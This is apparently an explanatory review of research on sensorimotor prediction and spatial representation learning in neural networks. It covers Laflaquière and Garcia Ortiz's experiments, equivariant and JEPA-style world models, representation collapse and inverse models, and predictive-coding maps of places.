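A conference reviewer asked whether the results would hold for a body with many more degrees of freedom. The published paper includes two bodies with six motors. In the grid, a random matrix mixes six distorted motor settings, and only two of the resulting combinations move the sensor. In the room, the arm has four hinges and two extendable segments. These bodies needed a larger encoder, and the arm also needed twice as many transitions, but the three kinds of exploration produced the same pattern. Six motors is still few for an animal, and random sampling covers the possible postures more thinly with every motor added.

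### Where the pressure comes from

The sensory error doesn't strictly require a spatial code. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz concede that the predictor could in theory work with any code that keeps all the information, because it could learn to undo any distortion the encoder introduced. They leave open why training leads to a spatial code.

The predictor's structure probably explains the regular distances. Its first layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily subtract **h**ₜ from **h**ₜ₊₁. If the codes are an affine copy of the positions, the result depends only on the displacement, which is what the predictor needs when the scene moves between jumps. If the codes were unevenly spaced, the same displacement would give a different result in each part of the space, and the later layers would have to learn each case. Training tends to find the simpler solution. If this is right,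 the regular distances come from prediction together with an architecture that easily computes differences. Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by giving the predictor a first layer that can't subtract.

The experiment also does not test half of the original hypothesis, which is that spatial codes help an agent predict what it has not yet experienced. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz showed that spatial codes appear during training, but they did not evaluate how well their networks generalised. It would be fairly easy to test directly whether networks with such codes predict unfamiliar transitions better than networks without them.

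Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz describe their agent as having no prior knowledge, which is true of its body and its sensors. But they chose much of what it experienced:

- They drew motor states evenly from the whole range, and the sensor jumped between them instantly. An agent that moved by habit would visit some postures often and others never.
- The whole room moved rigidly and stood still at the right moments.
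- The camera never turned, so position was the only thing about it that could vary.
- The sensors had no noise. According to the conference's summary of the discussion of Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's paper, the reviewers debated whether nearby positions would still produce reliably similar sensations with realistic sensors.

The researchers also used the true positions to fit the linear formula. The network never received these positions, so this doesn't undermine the result, but it means that an observer who knows the true positions can find the map in the network. The agent used the map only to predict, not to reach for an object or choose a shorter path.

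In the published reviews of Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's paper, one reviewer found the result sensible but thought it "natural and obvious" that such properties would emerge in this setup. Another saw no clear advantage over older methods such as self-organising maps, which place similar inputs close together, and slow feature analysis, which looks for quantities that change slowly. One answer to the second criticism is that a code for motor states, unlike a map of sensations, can stay the same from one room to the next. The first criticism is harder to dismiss because the derivation above makes the result look natural, but an experiment from the year before shows that it isn't guaranteed.

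### Perfect prediction without a map

*Learning Representations of Spatial Displacement through Sensorimotor Prediction* (Garcia Ortiz and Laflaquière, 2018) studied an agent that can reach the same place by many sequences of turns and steps. Ideally, the agent should represent all of these sequences as one displacement. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, condensed the motor commands into 50 numbers. A predictor then used these numbers and the starting sensation to predict the sensation at the end.

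In the simplest world, the agent moved on a lattice of 6 by 6 points. It sensed only the label of its current point and the direction it was facing, and all labels were equally different from one another. The network learned to predict perfectly for sequences of up to five commands, but its codes had no spatial organisation. Garcia Ortiz and Laflaquière suggest that the task was so simple that the network could use separate codes for sequences with the same result.

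They obtained an orderly map only by adding an inverse model, which had to infer a movement's code from the sensations before and after it. Two movement sequences that lead from the same start to the same end give the inverse model identical inputs, so it can recover both codes only if they are alike. The inverse model therefore directly requires such sequences to have similar codes, which sensory prediction alone did not.

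The lattice and the 2019 grid are both discrete, but neighbouring squares in the grid give similar readings by design. Two postures that lead to nearly the same place therefore have nearly the same sensory consequences, and a smooth network can treat them alike. The lattice's labels don't indicate which points are close together. The tasks and networks also differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that some of the spatial structure credited to prediction comes from sensations that vary smoothly across space.

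The inverse model was unnecessary in a continuous world. There, the agent moved around a walled area of 40 by 40 units, using nine distance sensors that covered the half-circle in front of it. After training on sequences of six commands, the codes varied mainly along directions that matched forward movement, sideways movement and turning. When the turns were large enough for left and right turns to end in the same orientation, the codes for orientation formed a circle. A second agent, which could also step sideways and turn its head, produced similar maps.

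The evidence for these maps is weaker than in the 2019 experiment, because Garcia Ortiz and Laflaquière judged them from coloured plots without a numerical score. They acknowledge that a distance sensor already provides spatial information. The second agent's prediction error rose from 1.54 to 2.67 as the maximum turn of the body grew from 36 to 216 degrees, although they describe its predictions as unaffected by larger turns. The agent that only turned and moved forward had an error of about 2.3 or 2.4 throughout.

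### Several rooms and a body that hops

An agent in the 2019 experiment had data from only one room. One reviewer of Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's paper attributed the need for a moving scene to "dataset completeness" and thought that a network trained in a still scene was overfitting, that is, learning the peculiarities of its limited data. If so, more varied scenes might be enough to get the distances right.

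In Laflaquière's 2020 experiment, an agent explored ten rooms in turn, collecting 10,000 transitions in each. It had a base that could hop around the floor and an arm with a camera. One of its four motor readings was a distractor with no effect on the arm. In the normal condition, the agent repeatedly hopped and then took up two random postures without moving its base. In the control conditions, it either also hopped between the two postures or never hopped.

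Laflaquière ran each condition 30 times and compared the codes with the true positions using

*D*_α = average of |*d*(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ) − *d*(**p**ᵢ, **p**ⱼ)| · exp(−α *d*(**p**ᵢ, **p**ⱼ)),

where *d* is a distance divided by the largest one in its set. With α = 0, every pair counts equally, so the score measures how well the distances match overall. With α = 10, nearby pairs dominate. Before computing the score, Laflaquière stretched the true positions to fit the codes, not the other way round, so a bent surface counts as an error. This makes it a stricter test than *D*_metric.

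When the agent hopped during transitions, both scores were high. When it never hopped, it still got the neighbourhoods right and ignored the distractor and the arm's spare joint, but its overall distances were only moderately accurate and varied a lot from run to run. Hopping between transitions gave equally accurate neighbourhoods and the most accurate overall distances.

Ten different rooms therefore did not substitute for movement within a room. Even a thousand still scenes should do no better, because they would leave the same stretching undetected. The reviewer is right that the network needs more complete data, specifically views of the same scene from a shifted base.

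### Turning

The camera's orientation also stayed fixed in the 2020 work. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz had identified the difficulty with rotation two years earlier. Rotations form loops, so four quarter turns return a camera to its original orientation. A flat map can't represent those turns as equal steps in one direction, because such steps never lead back to the start.

Godon and colleagues include turns by dropping positions and distances. Their simulated robot slides and turns beneath a greyscale picture on the ceiling, which it views through a 10-by-10-pixel camera. It has seven actions: staying still, moving by one pixel in each of four directions, and turning by 90 degrees either way. The robot has no information about what any of them does. It can check whether two pixel values are equal but not whether they are similar, so unlike a neural network, it can't benefit from smoothness.

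For each action, the robot keeps a 100-by-100 table that records which pixel's value might move to which other pixel. At first every pairing is possible. Each time the robot performs the action, it strikes out the pairings whose values don't match. In one run, about seven trials per action were enough to leave only the correct pairings. In parts of a picture where too many pixels looked the same, such as the sky, the robot needed 17 trials on average and sometimes 35.

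The finished tables are matrices, so the robot can multiply two of them to predict the result of one action followed by another. By comparing the products, it finds that moving left undoes moving right, that moving forward and moving left give the same result in either order, and that four quarter turns have the same result as doing nothing. When Godon and colleagues removed the action for moving left, the products still showed that the robot could move left by turning clockwise, backing up, and turning anticlockwise.

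Turning also lets the robot compare lengths in different directions. The products show that stepping left and then turning left has the same result as turning left and then stepping forward. If turning preserves lengths, the sideways step must be as long as the forward step.

The designers made this easier by matching the robot's actions to its camera's pixel grid. A quarter turn maps a square array of pixels exactly onto itself, unlike a 45-degree turn. Even one-pixel steps slightly violate the theory's conditions, because a row of pixels at the edge receives new input each time. Noise would be a bigger problem, since a single false mismatch permanently rules out a correct pairing. Godon and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no entries with probabilities. They also argue that neural networks trained for prediction learn the same structure of combined actions. But their robot found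 it using a procedure they wrote for that purpose, so the simulation doesn't show that a network would learn it from prediction error.

No independent group appears to have repeated the 2019 experiment, and its authors' next goal, a sensor that moves and turns freely in three dimensions, remains open for that design. A different kind of network can handle rotations. Keurti, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Homomorphism Autoencoder*, represent each action as a matrix that multiplies the code of the current image to give the code of the next one. An object that slides across a screen and reappears on the other side moves in a loop, and so does an object that rotates. To represent a movement through an angle θ round such a loop, the network can use two numbers and the matrix

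(cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ).

After a full circle this matrix leaves the code unchanged, so the loop causes no trouble.

The agent performs random actions and receives a scrambled copy of each motor signal, but no information about how the actions combine. However, Keurti and colleagues assume that the actions belong to a transformation group, and they build the network to produce only invertible matrices. Because they encode the image, and not the posture as Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz did, their map describes the state of the object in view rather than the position of the agent's sensor.

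To keep the network from encoding every image the same way, Keurti and colleagues also make it predict two steps ahead and reconstruct the actual images from its predictions.

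## Does the result hold when a model learns from images and predicts its own internal states?

Prediction alone is not enough in this case. Ivashkov and colleagues obtained an orderly map of positions by also training their network to recover the agent's actions. But in their clearest experiment, the actions were already displacements in space, so the network did not have to discover which movements were equal.

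### Why networks predict latent representations, and how these collapse

The networks that Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz trained in 2019 predicted sensory readings, the largest of which was a small image of 768 numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Many of these describe background that doesn't affect what the agent should do, and others are unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the precise location of each leaf on a tree. Many recent world models, which are networks that predict what will happen next, therefore predict the latent representation of the next image instead of the image itself. The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed this design in 2022 and called it the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

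The design removes a safeguard. Sensory readings come from the world, so training can't make them any easier to predict. A latent representation comes from the encoder, which training adjusts. Write *E* for the encoder, *F* for the forward model, **o**ₜ for the current image and **a**ₜ for the action. The network has to minimise the average of

|*F*(*E*(**o**ₜ), **a**ₜ) − *E*(**o**ₜ₊₁)|².

If *E* gives every image the same code and *F* always outputs that code, the error is exactly zero. This is representation collapse.

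Keurti and colleagues prevented it by having their network reconstruct images, which again requires it to model every pixel. Ivashkov and colleagues dropped the reconstruction. Both models build on earlier work about what it means for a representation of images to reflect the structure of the world.

### Symmetries, and what still images leave out

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, use the example of a grid that wraps round, where an object can move horizontally or vertically and can change colour in steps round a circle of hues. Their definition rests on equivariance. If *a*(**o**) is the image that results when the action *a* changes the image **o**, then

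*E*(*a*(**o**)) = *F*(*E*(**o**), *a*).

Moving the object and then encoding the new image gives the same code as encoding the first image and then applying the matching internal change. Higgins and colleagues call a code disentangled if it also splits into parts that each respond to one kind of change, such as horizontal movement or a change of colour.

Rotations in three dimensions do not split like this. The result of two 90-degree turns about different axes depends on their order, so a code can't have a separate part for each axis. Higgins and colleagues offered a definition but no learning method, though they suggested that an agent could find the natural way to split the changes by acting in the world.

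Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that still images are not enough. Suppose an action moves an agent's colour one step through a cycle. In one world the cycle is red, green, blue, and in another it is red, blue, green. A set of unordered images contains the same three pictures in both worlds, so it doesn't show what the action does. They count too many alternative worlds, because they treat "red, green, blue" and "green, blue, red" as different orders when both describe the same cycle, but one alternative is enough for the argument.

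The proof concerns unordered images. A video without action labels also shows which states follow one another, but it doesn't show which action caused each change.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also point out that a constant code is equivariant, since leaving the code unchanged always gives the right answer. They show that two numbers are enough to describe a position on the wrapped grid, but the code needs four if every action is to change it linearly. With one number per direction, a step to the right would multiply that direction's number by one constant and add another. Enough steps lead back to the start, so each step must either leave the number unchanged or flip it between two values. Neither can encode position on a loop of more than two positions, so each loop needs two numbers, such as a cosine and a sine.

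Their network learned a four-number code from 15,000 transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image. The matrices it learned for the four actions came very close to the ideal ones. But the researchers had fixed most of the entries in each matrix in advance, which kept horizontal and vertical movement separate in the code. When they let the network learn every entry, the actions still changed the code linearly, but the code mixed the two directions.

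Keurti and colleagues fixed less in advance. They passed each displacement of a heart-shaped object through a random neural network, which turned it into 50 numbers, and gave their model these numbers instead of the displacement itself. The model still learned a code in the shape of a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which is the right shape for two directions that both loop back to where they started. With three differently shaped objects, it learned a separate torus for each, so the code represented which object it was separately from where it was.

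They also trained the model on images of a rabbit rotating in three dimensions. The training turns were smaller than 30 degrees about each axis, but repeating the learned changes rotated the rabbit through full circles. The predictions stayed accurate over 128 steps. As Higgins and colleagues had argued, the code did not split into one part per axis.

### Recovering the action

Ivashkov and colleagues add an inverse model *I*, which estimates the action from the codes of the images before and after it. If **h**ₜ is the code of the image **o**ₜ, the three networks together minimise the average of

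|*F*(**h**ₜ, **a**ₜ) − **h**ₜ₊₁|² + λ |*I*(**h**ₜ, **h**ₜ₊₁) − **a**ₜ|²,

where the number λ sets the weight of the second term. If the encoder collapses, the inverse model receives the same input every time and can do no better than guess the average action. To improve on that guess, the codes have to differ in ways that depend on the action. This rules out complete collapse, but the codes could still lose everything that doesn't help to identify the action.

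In the simplest test, a "dot world", each image shows one small dot on a white 64-by-64-pixel canvas, and an action moves the dot by up to 16 pixels horizontally and vertically. The code for each image has 64 numbers. After training on 250,000 random transitions, Ivashkov and colleagues encoded images of the dot at regularly spaced positions and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Two of the 64 directions accounted for almost all the variation. The codes formed a nearly square grid along these two directions, and neighbouring positions stayed neighbours. The grid was slightly distorted at the edges, where the positions were unlike those in training.

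When they removed the inverse model and changed nothing else, every position received essentially the same code.

### From single actions to sequences

The forward loss trains the network towards equivariance, and Ivashkov and colleagues prove that equivariance carries over to sequences. Let *a*₁₂ be the action with the same result as *a*₁ followed by *a*₂. If the code is exactly equivariant, then

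*F*(*E*(**o**), *a*₁₂) = *E*(*a*₂(*a*₁(**o**))) = *F*(*E*(*a*₁(**o**)), *a*₂) = *F*(*F*(*E*(**o**), *a*₁), *a*₂).

Each step applies equivariance once, so the internal change for the combined action equals the two separate internal changes carried out in turn. Multiplying the tables of Godon and colleagues' robot had revealed the same correspondence.

The theorem requires that every sequence of actions match some single action. This isn't quite true in the dot world, where two steps of 16 pixels make a step of 32, which the agent never takes. Trained networks are also only approximately equivariant. In the example Ivashkov and colleagues show, the forward model predicted five steps in a row, each from its previous prediction, and the predictions stayed close to the codes of the actual images.

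A constant code satisfies the theorem too, and so does a "code" that simply copies the image. The inverse model excludes the constant code.

The changes the network learned in the dot world were simpler than the theorem requires. Each action shifted the code by about the same amount wherever the dot was:

*F*(**h**, **a**) ≈ **h** + ρ(**a**).

No term in the loss requires this. Ivashkov and colleagues suggest that it emerges during training because the inverse model can then compute the action from the difference between two codes.

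This also explains the regular grid. Let **b** be the code of the dot at some starting position. After a displacement **p**, its code is **b** + ρ(**p**). By the theorem, ρ(**p** + **q**) = ρ(**p**) + ρ(**q**). A continuous function with this property is linear, so the code is A**p** + **b** for some matrix A. The codes are therefore an affine copy of the true positions, which is exactly what an agent can recover by comparing sensations in shifting scenes.

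Shifts add up to the same total in any order, so they can't represent turns and steps together. Ivashkov and colleagues also don't expect shifts to work for loops, at boundaries, or when objects push one another.

### What the actions already contain

The 2019 network needed a scene that moved between jumps to learn regular distances. The dot world's network didn't, because its action labels already identified equal steps. The action "five pixels to the right" has the same label everywhere on the canvas, whereas a naive agent has to discover that these steps are equal.

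A naive agent's motor signals could distort the map of space it learns, as in Terekhov and O'Regan's tray example. There, motor readings 0, 1, 2 and 3 put the sensor at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4. If an action is a change in the reading, the action "+1" moves the sensor one unit from reading 0 but two units from reading 1. A code that shifts by the same amount for every "+1" would space the four readings evenly and so misrepresent the distances between the sensor's positions.

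Ivashkov and colleagues did not test such a case, but their results for a simulated arm with two joints fit this reasoning. The network encoded the arm's two joint angles. Each angle forms a loop, and together they form a torus, which fits into four numbers:

(cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂).

The codes varied appreciably in four directions, and when Ivashkov and colleagues plotted any three of them, they saw the cylinder that a torus of this kind should produce. This code suits the task, since the image shows the whole arm and the goal is to match a target posture. But it maps postures, whereas the earlier studies were about how an agent gets from postures to positions.

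Keurti and colleagues' scrambled actions are closer to a naive agent's motor signals because the 50 numbers representing each displacement have no obvious relation to it. But the same displacement always produces the same 50 numbers, wherever the object is.

The dot world's designers also built some of the images' geometry into the model. Its encoder is a convolutional network, which combines each pixel with its neighbours, so it doesn't have to learn which pixels are adjacent. The 2019 network received its pixels as a plain list, without this information. A fixed camera also shows the dot or the arm from outside, so the agent sees its body as one object among others, whereas the naive agents of the earlier studies sensed their surroundings from a moving body.

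### Controllable dimensions are not always spatial

Ivashkov and colleagues repeated the dot-world experiment with four other arrangements of dots.

| Arrangement | Controllable dimensions | Significant dimensions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Two dots that move independently | 4 | 4 |
| Two dots that move together | 2 | 2 |
| One controlled dot and one that moves at random | 2 | 2 |
| Two independent dots, a pair that moves together, and a random dot | 6 | 6 |

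The network ignored the random dots although they were plainly visible. Their positions don't help the inverse model, and the forward model can't predict them because they are random, so encoding them would only increase the error. But a dot that circled steadily by itself would be easy to predict, so encoding it might not increase the error. The experiment doesn't show whether the network would ignore such a dot. Ivashkov and colleagues also warn that the network might encode an uncontrollable object whose movements happen to correlate with the agent's actions.

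Another experiment used a triangle that moves and turns. The researchers used the same kind of images throughout but varied which changes counted as actions. They trained a separate network to redraw the image from the code. When the agent controlled both position and rotation, the redrawn triangle was sharp. When it controlled only position and the triangle turned at random, the redrawn image was a round blur in the right place. With no actions at all, the code collapsed.

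These experiments count the dimensions the agent can control, which can differ from the number of dimensions of space. For example, two dots that move independently in the same two-dimensional plane have four controllable dimensions. The virtual rat's algorithm counted only changes that the world could also cause, but the sensorimotor world model does not make this comparison. If an action could also change the dot's colour, the code would probably gain a dimension for colour. Similarly, when Keurti and colleagues let the actions change the rabbit's hue as well as its orientation, their model learned hue as a fourth kind of change alongside the three rotations.

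### Positions, angles and plans

Ivashkov and colleagues used four simulated tasks with richer images. In TwoRoom, a dot travels between two rooms through a door. Reacher is the arm with two joints. In Push-T, a dot pushes a T-shaped block into place, and in the cube task, a robot gripper moves a cube on a table. The code has 192 numbers.

They compared their model with SIGReg, the method that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) use in *LeWorldModel* to prevent collapse. SIGReg requires the codes to follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. During training, it projects the codes onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve along them, so a constant code incurs a large penalty.

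To find out what the codes contained, Ivashkov and colleagues trained probes, small separate models that estimate a physical quantity from the code. The table gives the scores for linear probes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Quantity | Sensorimotor model | SIGReg | Forward model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: agent's position | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.832 |
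| Reacher: joint angles | 0.946 | 0.999 | 0.647 |
| Push-T: agent's position | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.293 |
| Push-T: block's position | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.352 |
| Push-T: block's orientation | 0.664 | 0.931 | 0.202 |
| Cube: cube's position | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Cube: gripper's position | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.902 |
| Cube: gripper's opening | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.269 |

The sensorimotor model did worst on the orientation of the Push-T block. A more flexible probe raised its score to 0.882, but raised SIGReg's to 0.987. The model probably does poorly here because the agent moves the block only by touching it. Most of the time, the agent's change of position is enough to identify the action, so training the inverse model does little to make the encoder record the block's orientation.

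The network with only a forward model did not collapse completely on these tasks, but it scored lowest on every quantity. In TwoRoom, the more flexible probe recovered the agent's position from the network's code almost perfectly, with a score of 0.991, but the network still planned far worse than the other two models.

Planning depends on distances between codes. The program encodes the current image and an image of the goal, samples 300 sequences of actions, and uses the forward model to predict the final code for each sequence. It keeps the 30 sequences whose final codes are closest to the goal's code, samples new ones like them, and repeats this 30 times. So states that are close together in the task should have similar codes, and it isn't enough for the code to contain the position in some form.

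With goals 25 steps away and a limit of 50 steps, the sensorimotor model succeeded in 84% of trials on the cube task, compared with 59% for SIGReg. The two models performed about equally on the other three tasks. When the goals were further away, the sensorimotor model remained reliable in TwoRoom and on the cube task, but both models got worse on Push-T.

The comparison somewhat favours the sensorimotor model. Ivashkov and colleagues chose a different λ for each task based on how well the model planned, from 0.1 for TwoRoom to 30 for Push-T, but used the same SIGReg weight for all four. The λ that worked best in TwoRoom made planning on Reacher almost random. The SIGReg version also predicted from a single image, whereas Maes and colleagues had used three on Push-T and the cube task.

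### Good codes without an inverse model

LeWorldModel shows that a network can encode positions well without having to recover actions, though its forward model still receives them. On Push-T, linear estimates from its codes correlated at 0.97 with the agent's true position and 0.99 with the block's.

Maes and colleagues also measured the model's prediction error when something impossible happened. The error rose sharply in all three environments when an object suddenly jumped to a random place, but the increase was smaller and not statistically significant when an object suddenly changed colour. The model therefore responds differently to Poincaré's changes of position and changes of state, although nobody trained it to separate them.

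But its codes don't show the number of dimensions. Ivashkov and colleagues found that the SIGReg codes varied in many directions, with no sharp drop after the first few. The method causes this, because a flat map of a room varies in only two directions, and a network that has to spread its codes evenly over 192 directions must bend or crumple the map. Maes and colleagues suspect that this is why LeWorldModel planned worse than two other models in TwoRoom, the simplest of their environments.

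Rotation was difficult for LeWorldModel too. On the cube task, the gripper's position predicted from the model's codes had a correlation of 0.99 with its true position, but the correlation for rotation was only 0.12. A rival model whose encoder was pretrained on about 124 million images reached 0.83 for rotation. Ivashkov and colleagues don't report probing their own model for the gripper's rotation.

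Later papers in 2026 argue that a code can avoid collapse and still lose important information. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) describes a failure called static collapse, using a version of the cube task with random backgrounds. The Gaussian requirement does not guarantee that different states of the same scene get different codes. Presumably the network can meet much of the requirement by encoding the background, which varies between scenes and is easy to predict within each scene.

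*AVL-JEPA* (2026) extends the criticism to methods that rely on inverse models, arguing that these methods mostly prevent the codes as a whole from collapsing and can still lose information about causes and effects. The poorly encoded orientation of the Push-T block looks like an example.

According to *Delta-JEPA* (2026), an inverse model that receives two complete codes may also take a shortcut, using clues in either code instead of the change between them. The TwoRoom data could allow this because a script always steered the agent towards the door and then towards its target, so the agent's position alone gives a lot of information about its next action. The dot world's random displacements make this shortcut much less useful. *Delta-JEPA* removes the shortcut by giving the inverse model only the difference between the two codes. This builds subtraction into the network, which may also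 have made distances regular in the 2019 experiment.

*No Gaussian Required* (2026) supports the basic idea with a different training task. Its network has to identify the correct action among alternatives instead of estimating the action's value, and this also prevented collapse without constraining the distribution of the codes.

### Learning from video without actions

All these models learn from recorded actions, which most video lacks. Assran and colleagues trained the encoder of V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video without recorded actions. The network receives a video with some patches missing and predicts their latent representations. To prevent collapse, a second copy of the encoder produces the target representations. This copy changes slowly, and the prediction error doesn't adjust it directly.

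To control a robot, they then froze the encoder and trained a new forward model on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, this time with actions. Each action consists of seven numbers that give the changes in the hand's position along three axes, its orientation, and its grip. The model also receives the hand's current position and orientation. So, as in the dot world, the designers describe movement in spatial coordinates from the start.

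Using this model, robot arms moved their hands to within 4 centimetres of a goal shown in an image, in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. The model has to infer the directions of the movement axes from the camera image, which is often impossible because the robot's base may be out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one example, the correct movement was 10 centimetres along one axis, but the model gave its best rating to a movement of about 5 centimetres in the right direction.

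This leaves open how much geometry the video alone provides. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, used small networks to estimate three-dimensional properties of a scene from the internal codes of several large video models. Although the best video generators had learned only from flat video, they did very well, sometimes better than large models trained specifically for three-dimensional tasks.

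This result counts against the strongest reading of Poincaré's claim that a being that never moved could not discover space, because a network that never acts can acquire a lot of information about the layout of scenes. But the cameras that filmed the videos often moved, and nearby things shift more than distant ones when a camera moves sideways, so the videos contain the effects of movement that the network didn't cause. The small additional networks also need correct three-dimensional answers to learn how to interpret the codes, much as the linear fit in the 2019 experiment used the true positions. And a video model cannot distinguish changes it caused from other changes, which is the distinction Poincaré's argument starts from.

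The missing actions may be recoverable from the video. *Action Forcing* (2026) presents a method that estimates the camera's movement in ordinary unlabelled video and uses the estimates as action labels for a world model. Backward movement made up less than 1% of the training data, yet the model learned to reverse, to move in proportion to the size of the command, and to combine driving with steering. It could also stay still on command, which most of the other systems compared struggled to do. The method estimates the movements before the world model is trained, so the model still learns from views paired with movements.

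## Can prediction from a first-person view yield a map of places?

Prediction from a first-person view can yield a map of places if the network remembers earlier views. Several networks have learned their location in a simulated world by predicting their next sensory input. But most received ready-made information about their movements, such as a compass direction, and researchers usually needed the true positions to find the map inside the network.

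The hopping agent in Laflaquière's 2020 experiment learned where its camera was relative to its base, but not where the base was in the room. To build an allocentric map, which describes places relative to the surroundings, an agent can recognise a place from the view, or it can start from a known place and add up its movements, a process neuroscientists call path integration.

An agent cannot locate itself from its current view alone if two places look alike. It can also estimate its position by adding up its movements (path integration), but the errors accumulate. If every step adds an independent error of about 5 centimetres in each direction, the typical error after 400 steps is 5 × √400 = 100 centimetres in each direction. An agent therefore does best if it tracks its movements and uses distinctive views to correct its estimated position.

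### Two red rooms

In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, Gornet and Thomson (2023) built a virtual circular corridor of five rooms to study places that look alike. Clockwise, the rooms are red, green, red, blue and yellow, and the two red rooms are identical. Here, A is the red room between yellow and green, and B is the one between green and blue.

Suppose an agent moves one room at a time and sees only the colour of the room it is in. If it always walks clockwise and predicts the next colour from the current one, it will be right in the green, blue and yellow rooms, but in a red room it can only guess between green and blue, so on average it will be right four times out of five. To do better, it has to remember how it reached the red room.

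| Previous colour | Direction of the last move | Present colour | Room | Next colour clockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Clockwise | Red | A | Green |
| Green | Clockwise | Red | B | Blue |
| Green | Anticlockwise | Red | A | Green |
| Blue | Anticlockwise | Red | B | Blue |

An agent that only walks clockwise needs to remember only the previous colour to tell the two red rooms apart. If it can walk both ways, it also needs to remember the direction of its last move, because it can enter either red room from the green one.

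Gornet and Thomson prove that no method can reliably locate an agent from single views in a world where two rooms look identical. If *f* gives the view at each place and *f*(A) = *f*(B), then any function *d* that infers place from view has *d*(*f*(A)) = *d*(*f*(B)), so it gives the same answer in both rooms and must be wrong in at least one.

Memory can't always help either. If the rooms were red, green, red and green, the agent would sense the same colors before and after each red room. It could then predict perfectly while treating the corridor as a loop of two rooms, because telling two places apart improves prediction only if the difference between them affects what the agent will sense.

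We can describe the ideal prediction with probabilities. Write *x*ₜ for the agent's place at time *t* and *o*ₜ for its view. Then

P(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*₀, …, *o*ₜ) = Σ P(*x*ₜ | *o*₀, …, *o*ₜ) · P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*ₜ) · P(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *x*ₜ₊₁),

where the sum runs over all possible present and next places. The agent estimates where it is from everything it has seen, works out where it will be next, and predicts the view from there. Gornet and Thomson derive a version of this formula that sums over whole paths. It shows that a map is enough for good predictions, but a network with sufficient capacity could instead memorise which view follows each history.

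### Random cards on a lattice

*Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations* (Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) tested which solution a network learns. In the experiment, 25 places formed a 5-by-5 lattice, and each had its own random set of five cards, so the cards gave no clue about which places were neighbours. A small network received the cards at the current place and an action (a step north, south, east or west, or staying put) and had to predict the next set of cards.

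The network's internal codes formed a lattice when the researchers plotted them along their two main directions of variation, even though the network could have memorised all 125 combinations of place and action instead.

The reason is similar to the parallelogram argument about motor steps. Before applying a fixed curve, the network's first layer adds a code **w** for the place to a code for the action. Let *s*′ be the place just north of *s*. Stepping north from *s* and staying put at *s*′ lead to the same cards. If the network also gives these two cases the same internal code, then

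**w**(*s*) + **w**(north) = **w**(*s*′) + **w**(stay),

and therefore

**w**(*s*′) − **w**(*s*) = **w**(north) − **w**(stay).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *s*, so every step north shifts the code by the same amount. In all the simulations, the network gave the two cases the same code, although a later layer could have produced the same prediction from different codes.

This result complicates what we can conclude from Garcia Ortiz and Laflaquière's lattice, where a network predicted perfectly without forming a map. The lattice's labels were as arbitrary as the cards, so smoothly varying sensations can't be essential for forming a map. One difference is that "north" has the same label and the same effect everywhere, whereas the lattice agent turned and stepped, so the effect of a step depended on which way it was facing. The lattice network also encoded sequences of movements rather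 than places.

Recanatesi and colleagues then tested first-person sensing. Their agent wandered a square arena of 64 by 64 positions with randomly coloured walls. Five sensors, spread over 90 degrees in front of it, measured the distance and colour of the wall. A recurrent network received these readings and the agent's step, and predicted the next readings. It received the step as one of eight compass directions or no movement, so it didn't have to work out the agent's direction of travel from turns.

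After training, individual units responded to particular parts of the arena. They resembled place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Place cells are found in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The three main directions of variation in the network's activity encoded the agent's position, and the next two encoded its orientation.

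As a control, Recanatesi and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same inputs to reproduce the current readings instead of predicting the next ones. They trained 50 small networks on each task. Only the predictive networks developed an orderly code for position. Networks that predicted without receiving the steps still encoded position, but in a less orderly way.

### A map from images alone

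Gornet and Thomson's network received no movement signals. Their main world, built in the game Minecraft, measured 40 by 65 units and contained a cave, a river with a bridge, and two stretches of forest that looked alike. The agent walked the shortest routes between random places while the network learned to predict the next image from earlier ones. An encoder processed each image separately, and a self-attention layer provided memory by combining information from the whole sequence. The network trained on 82,630 samples.

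The comparison was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a single image and reconstructs it. A further network, trained on the true positions, estimated the agent's location from each network's code. More than 80% of its estimates were within 7.3 units of the true position when it used the predictive code, and within 13.1 units when it used the autoencoder's. The autoencoder's code was the worse map even though the autoencoder reproduced images more accurately than the predictive network predicted them.

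The difference was clearest in the circular corridor, where the autoencoder's code placed views of one red room in the other. The predictive code separated the two rooms, with an average position error of only 0.071 units.

Gornet and Thomson conclude that predictive coding, their term for training a network by its prediction errors, is necessary for recovering a map, but their proof supports only the weaker claim that single views aren't enough. Their predictive network received a sequence of images and the autoencoder received only one, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of prediction and memory. The predictive network's codes from before the self-attention layer located the agent about as poorly as the autoencoder's codes did, which suggests that memory matters a great deal. The control in Recanatesi and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for prediction, because both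 of its networks had memory.

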